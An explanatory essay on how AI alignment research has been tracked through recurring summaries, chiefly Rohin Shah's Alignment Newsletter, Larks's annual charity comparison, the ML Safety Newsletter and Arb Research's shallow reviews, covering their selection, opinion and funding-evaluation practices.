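# Newsletters and annual reviews as the memory of AI alignment research

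## What are the alignment field's recurring summaries, and when did each appear?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Some of it deals with everyday faults, such as a chatbot flattering people when it should correct them, and some with systems that might one day act against their makers' wishes and be hard to stop. Later writers often prefer a broader term, technical AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Gavin Leech and co-authors, defines this as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. The definition covers alignment and some neighbouring subjects, including control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers, but it excludes misuse, policy and strategy.

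Since 2016, a handful of people have tried to keep a running account of alignment research through recurring summaries, which report a field's new work at intervals, whereas a survey paper does so once. Four of these series lasted long enough and covered enough of the field to serve as some kind of record: an annual charity comparison by the pseudonymous author Larks, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, the ML Safety Newsletter founded by Dan Hendrycks, and the yearly shallow reviews that Leech and co-authors began in 2023.

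### Why the field is hard to follow

A newcomer to most sciences can start from a few journals, but alignment has never had one that everybody reads. The founders of the Alignment Journal set out to supply one in 2026, arguing that no existing venue has a strong claim to be the field's main destination. In their view, traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences take some alignment papers but favour short-term gains in what models can do. Workshops filter weakly and give authors no formal publication. The rest of the work appears in preprints, technical reports and forum posts, where a few popular pieces get close scrutiny but most get little expert review.

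The search behind the 2025 shallow review supports their complaint, which might otherwise be discounted because they had a journal to promote. To find a year's work, Leech and co-authors collected every paper on arXiv (a site where researchers post papers with or without journal publication) that had "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. They added all papers by about 120 researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, every LessWrong post filed under AI, several conference and workshop pages, a year of Twitter, and the link lists that four other people keep.

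LessWrong is a discussion site with a long-standing interest in reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment researchers. "The forums" are these two sites and the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. Much alignment work appears there and never goes on to a journal. This was partly deliberate. The team that built the Alignment Forum thought it might have worked on a journal or a conference a generation earlier, but judged that an online forum would review ideas faster.

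Arb Research notes that a large part of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the reports of around 60 pages that the company issues with new models. Some research never becomes public and instead circulates among researchers in Google Docs. The 2025 reviewers called these "gdoc samizdat" and mostly left them out, along with conversations on the chat service Discord. Outsiders can't tell how much research they contain.

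Even the public part is hard to find by keyword search. "Alignment" also means lining up sequences such as strands of DNA, so the 2025 reviewers picked up papers on sequence indexing and had to remove them. Some academics write about "steerability" and never use the word "alignment".

The Guardrail, a weekly digest of AI safety research, reported screening 731 papers for the week of 12 January 2026 and 664 for the week after, and picked ten each time. A summary's coverage is the share of relevant published work it includes. The digest picked 1.5 per cent of the 664 papers, but this doesn't measure its coverage, because many of those papers may have had little to do with safety. Measuring coverage requires deciding what counts as relevant, and the makers of the four series decided this differently.

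Some of the work now has a formal home. AAAI, a large general AI conference, ran a separate alignment track for its 2026 meeting, with its own timetable for authors. On 22 October 2026 MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced that their journal was open for submissions, and its website already lists papers under review. The journal will not cover the whole field, though, because its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset vanished. In practice, this means theory and experiments that bear on theory. The journal rejects benchmark papers without review, along with tests of model capabilities that bring no conceptual advance and surveys without deep synthesis. Much current safety research falls into these categories, and the rule on surveys also excludes most summaries of that research.

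### The four series

The oldest recurring summary is Larks's charity comparison, which appeared yearly on the forums, with editions for 2016 through 2021. It was written for donors deciding where to give. Larks compared what each organisation had produced that year with its budget, and likened the role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and of a securities analyst assessing possible investments. In the 2018 edition, Larks wrote that, to Larks's knowledge, nobody else had attempted the task.

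Shah started the Alignment Newsletter while he was a PhD student at Berkeley. In *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*, Shah (2019) recalled that the first issue went out on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. A year later it had 889 subscribers, and by December 2021 it had more than 2,600, according to the EA Forum's wiki page *Alignment Newsletter*. The newsletter summarised individual papers and posts, often with an opinion, for readers who already cared about alignment and wanted to keep up with it. By September 2019, eight people were writing summaries and all of them could be paid for it, according to *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where the project began.

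Shah billed the Alignment Newsletter as weekly, and for its first three years it nearly was. Its index lists 52 issues before the one-year retrospective and 144 before the three-year one. Only 29 more followed in the fifteen months after April 2021, the second-to-last titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!" The last issue, #173, covered recent language model results from DeepMind and is dated 21 July 2022 in the audio edition, *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

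Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco. In ML Safety Newsletter's *[MLSN #1]: ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, he promised a monthly newsletter on empirical safety research that the broader machine learning community would find palatable. He arranged papers by topic: robustness (whether a model keeps working on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), monitoring, alignment, and "external safety", which included problems such as security holes in code written by an AI tool. The first issue appeared in 2021, since the second, ML Safety Newsletter's *MLSN #2*, mentioned a deadline of 10 January 2022 as still to come. By the ninth issue, the Center as a whole was writing the newsletter.

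The latest issue in this series is harder to date. In mid-June 2026, the commercial directory Reletter listed eighteen issues of the *ML Safety Newsletter*, the newest of them four months old. That puts #18 at about February 2026, and no later issue has surfaced. Eighteen issues since 2021 is roughly one every three months, whereas Hendrycks planned one a month. The Center for AI Safety also publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, a separate non-technical letter that covers elections, lawsuits and company news and reached #86 on 24 November 2026. The similar names can make the *ML Safety Newsletter* seem more frequent than it is.

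The shallow reviews are the newest of the four. The first appeared on 27 November 2023, according to LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* index. The second, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, came from a team led by technicalities, Stag and colleagues, who used their forum names. The third came out in December 2025 and covered the twelve months to 30 November 2025. Leech and co-authors sort work by agenda, meaning a line of research with a shared aim and method, which may span several organisations and many papers. They write for researchers new to the field and for anyone who needs to look something up. They call the reviews "shallow" because they spent only about two hours on each entry. The list still grew from about 200 links in 2023 to about 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly, they say, because they looked harder.

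No 2026 edition had appeared by 5 December 2026, which is not yet a sign of anything because the 2025 edition also came out in December. However, one of the authors said in a comment under the 2025 edition that they were thinking of replacing the annual list with one updated in real time.

| Series | First issue | Last known issue | Frequency | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity comparison | 2016 edition | 2021 edition | Yearly | Stopped |
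| Alignment Newsletter | 9 April 2018 | #173, 21 July 2022 | Close to weekly for three years, then irregular | Stopped |
| ML Safety Newsletter | 2021 | #18, about February 2026 | Planned as monthly; in practice about every three months | Not declared closed; no issue known since #18 |
| Shallow review | 27 November 2023 | Third edition, December 2025 | Yearly | No 2026 edition yet; authors considering a real-time version |

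From late July 2022 until late November 2023, the ML Safety Newsletter was the only one of the four series running. Hendrycks had designed it for outsiders to the field and limited it to empirical work, so no series aimed at the alignment field as a whole was publishing during those sixteen months, when ChatGPT came out. Other people did write summaries in the meantime. Several roundups of alignment papers by Quintin Pope are filed under *Newsletters*, a wiki entry on the forums in which Multicore and Shah (2020) called Shah's newsletter the most prolific on LessWrong.

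The series also drew on one another while they overlapped. Issue #78 of the Alignment Newsletter covered the end-of-year charity comparison, so some of Shah's subscribers probably first read Larks's verdicts there.

### Alerting, judging and keeping findable

A summary can help readers in at least three ways, and a series may be good at one and poor at another.

A recurring summary can alert readers to new work. Speed matters most for this purpose, because a summary that arrives a year later is of little use to someone choosing what to read this week. Hendrycks's first issue, for example, described papers that were still under review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Missing a paper matters less, since a reader who follows the field will probably hear of an important one some other way.

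Judging work is slower and more expensive, because the writer has to say whether it is sound or important and give reasons that a reader can check. Shah judged individual papers in his opinions, and Larks judged whole organisations. The 2025 shallow reviewers mostly declined to judge, saying they are specialists in almost none of what they list, and linked to other people's critiques instead. The Alignment Journal's founders tried paid reviewing on the proceedings of a 2025 conference. For each accepted paper, a reviewer also wrote a short public assessment to help readers decide whether to read it. The journal puts the total cost at about $850 a paper. At that rate, a similar review of the 800 links in the 2025 shallow review would cost around $680,000. Many of the links are blog posts that would need less attention than a paper, so the true cost might be well below that, but it would still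 be far more than a volunteer can give.

The third job is to keep work findable years later. One of the aims Leech and co-authors give is to help readers find "that thing you vaguely remember reading about". Shah's newsletter had a public spreadsheet for this, the newsletter database, which listed every summary it ever carried. Coverage matters a great deal for this purpose and speed hardly at all, because a search can't turn up a paper that nobody entered. Stable categories matter too, because if they change between editions, a reader following one line of research across several years has to work out which headings correspond. The 2025 reviewers say that their own scheme is specific to that year and will need adapting.

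The three jobs also last for different lengths of time after a series stops. Alerting ends with the last issue. Old judgements stay readable but go out of date. Larks's view of an organisation's 2018 budget is no guide for a donor in 2026, though it is decent evidence of how the organisation looked at the time. A database can stay useful as long as someone keeps it online, but only for the years it covers, and the Alignment Newsletter's ends in July 2022.

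## How did the Alignment Newsletter choose and summarise research?

Shah's newsletter grew out of a seminar at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Someone suggested that the members take turns finding new papers and sending them to one another. Shah already had a system for finding papers, so he offered to do it for everybody. He was also summarising papers for his own notes, so he added a quick summary of each one and said when a paper was worth reading in full.

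Shah sent these emails only to CHAI for a little under two months before the first public issue in April 2018. He held back because he thought a few failed newsletters would make people less willing to subscribe to new ones. He also resolved to keep going for at least six months, provided other people found the newsletter valuable. By the fourth email he was finding more than he could summarise, so he began sending some links without summaries. He also divided the items into more categories. He later posted public versions of the five internal emails, so the archive goes back to about February 2018.

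His one regret about this stage was not studying other newsletters first, such as Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research. He thought he might have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries from the start if he had. At first he only meant to give safety researchers a list of each week's relevant reading and help them decide what to open.

### From a paper to the email

Shah found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for sifting new arXiv papers. Sometimes he referred readers to another newsletter instead of writing his own summary. In *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (Shah, 2018), the entry for a Google tool called Talk to Books reads only "See Import AI". By April 2019 two of his sources were getting worse. Twitter kept showing him attention-grabbing material, and Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic work, had more or less stopped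 working for reasons he couldn't identify. He asked his readers for suggestions. The newsletter's selection therefore depended partly on recommendation software, and nobody can now check what that software failed to show him.

He took about five minutes to decide whether to include something. He set out his criteria only in 2021, when he devoted part of issue #149 of the Alignment Newsletter to its editorial policy, and he said they described his habits and were not a promise. An article had to contain a new conceptual point that the newsletter hadn't already covered, with decent evidence that the point was true, useful or worth considering. It also had to be plausibly helpful to an alignment researcher. Ordinary machine learning papers could meet these criteria, since researchers who have a good understanding of how AI is developing should do better alignment work.

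The newsletter usually left out replications because they weren't novel enough, although Shah said he might include one if he had doubted the original result. That makes sense for readers who want to know what is new, but it makes the database less useful to anyone checking whether a result from 2018 held up.

Each item that passed became a row in a spreadsheet, with columns including its category, title, authors, venue, year, summary and opinion. Shah had built a private version of the spreadsheet before the first public issue, to replace a Google Doc where he kept his reading. He wrote a script that generated the email from the spreadsheet. The script also gave an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if the summariser's name wasn't on a short list of contributors.

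Shah had built the system himself, so he could change it easily. When Richard Ngo began contributing in September 2018, Shah added a column for the summariser's name and altered a few lines of code. Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the ML Safety Newsletter, joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. Shah had been spending a lot of time copying links to old entries, so he created a tag for them. He typed the text to display and the title of the earlier entry, and the script added the link.

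Shah (2019), in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, described the last steps in producing each issue, which took about half an hour: assembling the summaries, sending the draft out for proofreading, correcting the typos and updating the database. By late September 2019 Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher, according to CHAI. The database was updated last even though the script built the email from it, probably because there were two copies, a private one that fed the script and a public one for readers.

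### Was the database the real product?

In 2019 Shah asked readers to think of him as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" rather than as someone who summarised papers every week. He wrote that the email was only the spreadsheet's changelog, a list of what had changed in it.

Shah suggested several ways to use the spreadsheet without reading the email. Someone starting a literature review could use the summaries in the relevant category to decide which papers to read. Someone who came across an interesting paper could search for its title first, since Shah expected most of his summaries to be more useful than the abstract. Searching for related words could also turn up other writing on an idea. He thought this worked best for ideas from outside academia, because Google Scholar already handled academic ones. This was probably the most valuable of the three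 uses, because much of the field's thinking appeared in forum posts.

Shah consulted the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of something he'd read long before. He warned that others would find it less useful. The categories were intuitive to him because he had chosen them, and he read far more than a typical researcher.

His later decisions fit the changelog idea less well. In the same retrospective, he considered paying people to write summaries, or letting anyone submit them, so that the database could become a fairly complete record of the safety literature, but decided that completeness wasn't worth the trouble. Four months later he recruited more writers, mainly to clear a backlog of over 100 articles and return to a weekly schedule.

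He treated bare links in a similar way. In 2019 he planned to keep adding links to the database even when the summaries fell behind. By 2021 he had stopped sending readers unsummarised links because nobody seemed to click on them. That was reasonable for an email, but clicks in the week of publication are a poor guide to what someone will search for five years later.

### One entry, part by part

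Issue #94 of the Alignment Newsletter, from April 2020, has an entry on Jesse Clifton's post "Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment". Shah put it under "Handling groups of agents", a heading he had used two years earlier in issue #3. The entry gives the post's title, then Clifton's name and a note that Shah wrote the summary.

The summary runs to three paragraphs. Clifton imagines two parties with different goals, each of which builds a learning AI system to act on its behalf. The parties could first agree on a fair measure of their joint welfare and let each system punish the other for departing from it, but two problems would remain.

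One problem is that many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. If the two AI systems follow strategies from different equilibria, like two drivers following opposite rules, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The other problem is that the systems may begin with different priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. This can also end badly, especially when threats are involved (Shah links the word "threats" to issue #86).

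Shah then gives his opinion. He agrees that these are hard problems, but he prefers the framing in a paper he co-wrote, and links to issue #70. In that framing, your best action depends heavily on who your partner is. You may not understand your partner well, and if you guess wrong you can do arbitrarily badly.

Without the links, a reader would have trouble finding this earlier material. Issue #86 includes work on threats between AI systems, but the Alignment Newsletter's index lists it as "Improving debate and factored cognition through human experiments". Issue #70 is listed under a title about helping humans who are still learning their own preferences. Issue #94 links to eight earlier issues in all, so a reader who started there could trace several lines of work backwards.

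Shah included in each summary only what he thought the authors would agree with, and put his own views in a separate opinion. He often let authors comment on both before publication, and sometimes posted a planned summary as a comment under the forum post it described. Authors were usually happy, apart from a few specific quibbles.

When Shah thought a claim was wrong, he usually left it out of the summary. If the claim was central to the article, he kept it and typically objected to it in the opinion. This is fair to authors, but it can make a summary more reliable than the paper it describes, because the summary leaves out the weaker side claims. Someone who reads only the database can't tell that the paper made them.

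Shah called the opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter". He argued that many papers are written more to impress than to inform, and that even honest authors tend to be too positive, since they wouldn't have written up an idea they thought unimportant. A researcher who took no part in the work can help readers judge how much it matters. Shah recognised that he couldn't easily provide this outside view for his own work. When issue #149 covered a paper he had co-written, he noted that he was an author and gave no opinion.

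### Why the opinions were mild

From the beginning, Shah avoided strong criticism of any particular piece of research. His first reason was that his criticisms were often too strong or based on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper or an agenda, he thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that he would view it more favourably after talking to the authors. He expected the same of any summariser, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they manage to put in writing. He also didn't want to alienate people, and he worried that such a widely read newsletter could spread his mistakes through the field.

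The 90 per cent figure is a prediction, and Shah offered no count of actual conversations to support it. It could also be accurate without justifying the policy. People tend to think better of work after a friendly talk with whoever did it, whether or not the work is good. Most readers will never have that talk, so they would benefit from being told when a paper fails to make its case in writing.

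The policy did allow mild disagreement. In issue #3, Shah wrote that he was surprised a certain reinforcement learning method worked, saw no obvious reason why it should, and asked anyone with an explanation to send it. In issue #94, another contributor, Zach, pointed out that a paper on imitation learning lacked an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method one at a time to see which matter. Stronger criticism went into a private version of the newsletter for CHAI, and Shah removed it from the public one.

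Shah conceded that this had drawbacks. Because he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say something false by accident or to leave a wrong impression. He also regarded disagreement as one of the main ways a field makes intellectual progress, and he was keeping some of it out of the newsletter. He accepted that because he argued more forcefully on the Alignment Forum, by email, in person and in the CHAI version. He suspected that the dry tone also lost him readers, though he wasn't sure this was bad.

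A commenter on the retrospective thought the policy was sensible, but said that because the newsletter contained so few strong negative opinions, they seldom felt an urgent need to correct anything. Corrections would have been useful to Shah, because apart from one colleague at CHAI, people commented on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks.

He was right that the arguments could happen elsewhere, but most of the places he named are private. The database therefore records his enthusiasm much better than his doubts, and where it shows a lukewarm opinion, he may have shared a much harsher one only with colleagues.

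### From advertising papers to explaining them

In April 2021, looking back over three years, Shah divided his summaries into advertisements and explanations. An advertisement gave the problem and the results so that readers could decide whether to open the paper. An explanation also covered the key insights behind the results, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers could learn from the paper without opening it. He believed he had been writing fewer advertisements and more explanations.

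In issue #3, for example, the whole summary of a new programming tool, TensorFlow Probability, is one sentence saying that TensorFlow now supports probabilistic programming. In issue #105, from 2020, Shah wrote seven paragraphs about Alex Flint's definition of optimisation. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to end up in a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even if something disturbs it along the way. Shah tested the definition on examples. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, qualifies because it would probably still reach a good solution if someone changed the network's parameters halfway through. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because, although it keeps water in a full bottle, it will never fill an empty one.

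Longer explanations left space for fewer papers. Issue #3 has 21 items, of which eleven have summaries, nine are bare links and one is the referral to Import AI. Issue #94 has eight summaries. Two issues are weak evidence, but Shah also reported in 2021 that he was summarising fewer articles per issue than two years before, although the field was producing more.

Shah devoted some whole issues to a single subject. Issue #121 covered biological anchors, a method that uses estimates of the computation done by brains and evolution to forecast when AI will transform the world. Issue #127 covered Cartesian frames, a mathematical account of the ways to divide the world into an agent and its environment. After readers rated these long summaries a little below the regular ones in a 2021 survey, he said he would probably write fewer of them.

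### How the selection narrowed

Shah's own understanding had always limited his coverage. He admitted in 2019 that he often skipped good work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals, because he found it hard to follow. In both issue #3 and issue #94, the only entry under the agent foundations heading is a link with no summary.

Over time his opinions also came to limit which articles he chose. He dated the change to shortly after the first retrospective, when he had worked in AI safety for about a year and a half. He probably still found everything confusing then, and felt that his views shifted wildly every few months. By 2021 he had a fairly firm framework and spent his time on its details. He had stronger views about what alignment researchers needed to know, and he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding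 of alignment. He wrote that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set.

Shah had seen this problem coming in August 2019, when he wrote that he had developed idiosyncratic beliefs and become worse at reading posts from the author's point of view. He expected to do worse than before on an Ideological Turing Test, which checks whether you can state a position so well that people who hold it take you for one of their own. This was one reason he recruited other writers, who he hoped would bring in a wider range of opinion. Six joined, but by 2021 Shah was again writing most of the newsletter. He was happy with that because he now saw it as being about his own views.

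The narrowing mainly affected areas related to alignment. In 2021 Shah still tried to cover almost every new high-quality paper or post directly about alignment. In the early days he had also tried to cover most good work in a few related areas, especially reward learning, in which an AI system works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback. As he grew interested in more areas, he couldn't keep up with them all, so he relied on quick intuitive judgements and left many good, relevant articles unsummarised. Readers can therefore infer very little about the quality of a paper in a related area from its absence from the database.

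Shah likewise told his readers that the newsletter had become a weaker overview of the field than it used to be, though he still thought it pretty good for the purpose. He also asked them not to treat it as an evaluation of people's work, even if they trusted his judgement completely, because he was often wrong about how important a piece of work was, even by his own standards. He picked the highlights at the top of each issue by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading the article, rather than by how important it was. He explained that a paper full of practical tips for training AI systems on human feedback might matter a great deal to the world, but he still probably wouldn't highlight it, because many of those researchers never work with such systems.

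## How did the annual charity comparison judge a year of research?

At the end of every year, Larks evaluated the work of each organisation and announced where he was giving his own money, whereas Shah asked readers not to treat his newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks still compared his weighing of output against budgets to GiveWell's work.

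Larks judged research output by reading the papers himself. He pointed out in the first edition that nobody can directly measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI, so he had no unit like the years of healthy life that GiveWell can estimate for a charity, or the profits that an investor can look at.

Sometimes the difference in budgets was large enough to decide the comparison anyway. In 2018 Larks compared two groups that study several kinds of catastrophe and mostly write strategy papers: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). He wasn't sure GCRI had produced less, but it had spent far less. The year before, he had put GCRI's spending at about $117,000 and CSER's annual budget at around £750,000, with perhaps a bit less than half of that going to AI. He donated to GCRI, and with a gap that large,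 he could have misjudged the papers quite badly and still been right to prefer it.

Other pairs were harder to compare. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a mathematical research group in Berkeley, spent around $1.75 million, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) spent about $1.4 million. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, but he thought nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped. He donated to both and gave somewhat more to MIRI.

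### From a year of papers to a verdict

The 2021 edition covered 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021, so that Larks could publish before the end of the year. He read public papers and forum posts, wrote a short paragraph on each one he reviewed, and gave it a tag so that readers could search by topic. He called his 21 tags unscientific, and they included both "NearTerm" and "ShortTerm". He listed each paper under its first author's organisation and usually named the other groups involved.

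He focused on papers partly because they are easier to measure than talks or campaigns. He also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work, and that political outreach to the general public probably did harm. Donors who disagreed would have had to adjust his rankings themselves, since an organisation that spent the year lobbying would look unproductive in them.

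Some of the verdicts included an argument that readers could check. Andrew Critch had written a post about how competition between AI-run companies could end in human extinction, even if each system behaved as its owners wished. Larks, who worked in investment, replied with textbook economics. He argued that competition fierce enough to force every firm to be efficient is good for customers, and that firms under that pressure couldn't afford the heavy defences they had in Critch's story. The best case he could make for Critch was that the firms were exploiting weak property rights, in which case the remedy might resemble a carbon tax.

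He had less to say about some of the technical work. He summarized Scott Garrabrant's paper on inferring the order of events in a few sentences and called it "excellent", and he admitted that he didn't understand one step of a proposal by Paul Christiano. He generally didn't check proofs, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. He noted that, as a non-expert, he found papers written mainly in words much easier to evaluate, although he thought technical papers were much more valuable.

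Larks emailed the organisations a few simple questions, mainly about money. By 2020 he was also asking whether anyone important had joined or left, and he found the organisations much more willing to mention arrivals than departures. He then sent organisations drafts of their own entries, reaching six in 2016 and at least 22 in 2021.

This gave the organisations a chance to correct his mistakes, but some also influenced what he published. FHI asked him to leave it out of the 2017 comparison. He agreed not to judge it as a place to donate, though he said it would have been a strong candidate. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, asked him to remove some wording about it, and he did.

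Larks listed his own donations at the end in rot13, an easily decoded cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. He strongly recommended that readers reach their own conclusions first, and the cipher kept them from seeing his by accident.

### How long could each organisation keep going?

An organisation's runway is how long it can operate on the money it has. Larks used it to judge how urgently each group needed donations, and in 2021 he calculated it like this:

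**Runway in years = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's planned budget**

AI Safety Support, which coached people starting out in the field, had around $440,000 and planned to spend around $650,000 in 2022, so its money would last about 0.7 years, or eight months. At its 2021 spending rate of only $170,000 a year, the same money would have lasted more than two and a half years. The low figure mainly reflected a plan to increase spending almost fourfold, so donors could learn from it that the expansion needed money, but much less about whether the organisation could survive.

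Larks called the figures only suggestive because of problems with the data. Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, had nearly $5.5 million but reported only about 16 months of runway, because it couldn't use restricted funds for its operations. CSER's grants ran out at various dates up to mid-2024, so he doubted that a single number meant much for it. FHI couldn't share its finances at all because Oxford had apparently banned it from fundraising. The formula also differed from the one Larks used in 2018, when he subtracted any funding already committed for the coming year from the budget before calculating runway. That method lengthens the runway of a group with steady grants.

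Even so, the figures affected his advice. In 2021 he was sceptical of charities that said they needed money to build up much more than 18 months of runway, whereas in 2018 he had set the limit at a year. He argued that reserves could be paying for research now, and that a charity with a lot of money in the bank has less need to convince donors of its value.

Larks also considered what would happen if donors always wanted a cautious charity to hold smaller reserves than it thought it needed. The charity would cut its work to make the money last, donors would then expect it to hold even less, and eventually its budget would fall to zero while the money went to groups that spent it sooner. He saw an advantage in this, because donations would turn into research more quickly. But how quickly a group spends its money is a poor way to judge it if it has to make long commitments. In the same edition,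 he noted that FHI had to fund a researcher's entire contract in advance, and he counted this against donating to it.

### Why did he judge organisations by their past work?

Larks thought many funders looked for a brilliant person who "gets it" and backed them. He saw some merit in this but worried that it rewarded skilful talkers and the funders' own friends. His investment background made him give more weight to results. Small donors also find it hard to pay individual researchers directly, and he argued in 2016 that judging organisations helps keep them accountable.

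He accepted that this was unfair to new organisations, whose value lies mostly in the future. He compared them to start-ups, which get their first money from people who know the founders well and sell shares to the general public only later, when there are results to inspect. He thought new research groups should rely on well-informed funders at first and turn to strangers once they had published something.

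CHAI, the centre where Shah began his newsletter, opened in August 2016 with more than $5 million. Larks declined to judge it that year because it had no track record. When he reviewed it in detail in 2018, the quality and quantity of its work impressed him, and he donated. He planned another significant donation in 2020, although he was a little concerned that Shah was leaving.

The policy worked for CHAI because large funders had already paid for its first years. A new group without such backers might never have built a record. Larks answered this objection in 2016, arguing that if a group's first funding was too small to produce any research, a little more was unlikely to help.

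Larks's cut-off date could also make a new organisation look as if it had published nothing. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its first publication missed that year's review by one day. Larks held it over for the next edition, which never appeared.

### Whom would the organisations fund?

In 2021 Larks also asked each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would most like to see funded. He hoped to use what researchers knew about one another's plans and abilities, which an outsider can't get from papers.

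The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects as well as to organisations. A general wish to "fund something that seems underfunded" came a distant second. Larks gave no vote counts. Some organisations wouldn't answer, and he thought those he knew better socially were more likely to answer. He also expected the question to favour well-known groups. Some respondents may have hoped for grants from the fund, but he reasoned that each could expect only a small share of any extra money and that most had answered honestly.

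Larks estimated that the fund granted about $4.96 million in 2021, 85 per cent of it to grants he would have made himself. He was much less happy with what it told donors. On 20 December its website still listed April's grant round as the latest, although there had been two since, and its running total of payouts was about $3.5 million too low. He donated to it anyway, because the fund had privately shown him drafts about its recent grants and he valued its support for independent researchers. BERI would probably have been his second choice.

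### Work that donors couldn't see or couldn't fund

MIRI was the hardest case for a method based on published papers. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. Larks agreed that some safety research might be dangerous to publish, and worried that researchers might reveal dangerous ideas to get funding if donors insisted on seeing their work. But donors who paid for unseen work could end up supporting people who had achieved nothing. As one solution, he suggested that major donors read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else.

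Larks had given to MIRI for many years, but in 2018 he wrote that he couldn't do so in good faith. He decided the same in 2020, though he thought MIRI had good people and that the little work it released was strong. That December MIRI announced that it was disappointed with the research programme it had launched in 2017 and was winding it down. Larks said this didn't much change his opinion, since he had never given the secret work much credit.

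Larks avoided a mistake by following the rule in this case, but he would have reached the same conclusion if the research had been a great success, because the rule gives almost no credit to unseen work. With the Long-Term Future Fund, he took a different approach, close to the one he had suggested in 2018. He read material that other donors hadn't seen and told them it was adequate, and they had to trust him.

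A second difficulty was that good research was moving to organizations that didn't need donations. By 2021 Larks thought a growing share of the best work came from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He could review their papers, but small donors had no practical way to support the research, so he suggested the companies as places to work instead. Several non-profits were also well funded, including MIRI, which had around $30 million, about five years' spending, and wasn't running a fundraiser.

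After the 2020 edition, one reader found that only four of the 17 organisations were publicly asking for donations. The Long-Term Future Fund also wanted money, according to the replies, and a CSER employee said that academic groups were always open to gifts. Still, identifying the best research was becoming a separate question from finding the best use of a donation, and Larks's comparison of output with budgets had been most useful when the two went together. In 2021 he decided to give to a fund that would choose for him, though he joked that this merely replaced the problem of evaluating organisations with that of evaluating the organisations that evaluate them.

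### What did readers have to take on trust?

In the first edition, Larks criticised Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, for a review of MIRI in which some of the analysts had close personal ties to the people they were assessing. He himself disclosed that he had been an intern at MIRI and had once applied for a job at FHI. In 2018 he listed the organisations where he had friends and those where he didn't, and in 2020 he added that his wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy.

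In the 2021 statement, by contrast, Larks wrote that he had acquired many conflicts of interest that year and couldn't disclose them all individually because of another ethical constraint. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict with any organisation in the review. A commenter objected that a warning about every organisation was little help, and suggested marking each conflict as mild or as moderate to strong. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and said he had put something like it in an earlier draft, but that the constraint prevented him from revealing even that he had a conflict with a particular group.

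Larks was open about the problem, but readers still couldn't correct for it. The review was meant to compare organisations, and a warning that applies equally to all of them gives no reason to rank any one higher or lower. The warning also weakens his assurance about what the Long-Term Future Fund had shown him in private. He partly recognised this, since he wrote that his donation that year was not a recommendation.

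Larks also held back some criticism. He thought the field's growth had brought in a lot of weak papers, many of which amounted to proposing that machine learning should learn ethics, and that peer review was bad at catching them. Most researchers ignored such work, which took little effort and offended nobody. But Larks saw a drawback to this silence. People he respected sometimes admired papers he found pointless, and he had learned only by chance of persuasive arguments against papers he admired himself. Newcomers without the right friends might never hear those arguments.

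Nevertheless, he largely kept to the custom in 2018, 2020 and 2021, saying that he disliked acting alone and, in the last two of those years, that he was selfishly averse to conflict. He made some exceptions, and in 2021 he dismissed one governance paper as "heavy on buzz words". Shah had also kept his harsher opinions private, partly because he thought he was likely to be wrong. Larks feared that his own were often right and that withholding them wasted other people's time. He also left out good papers for lack of time, and large groups such as CHAI produced more than he could cover, so a paper's absence doesn't mean he thought it was poor.

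### Could anyone judge depth this quickly?

Alex Flint, who had commented on drafts of the first two editions, published a long response to the 2020 edition. He admired the work and praised Larks for not simply counting papers. But he thought the most valuable quality in research was depth, meaning that it really advances our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He suspected that the papers in the review varied enormously in depth, and he had no idea how to quickly identify the deep ones. Even after several years, it was hard to say which work from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward. Yet Larks's conclusions depended on knowing what counted as valuable research.

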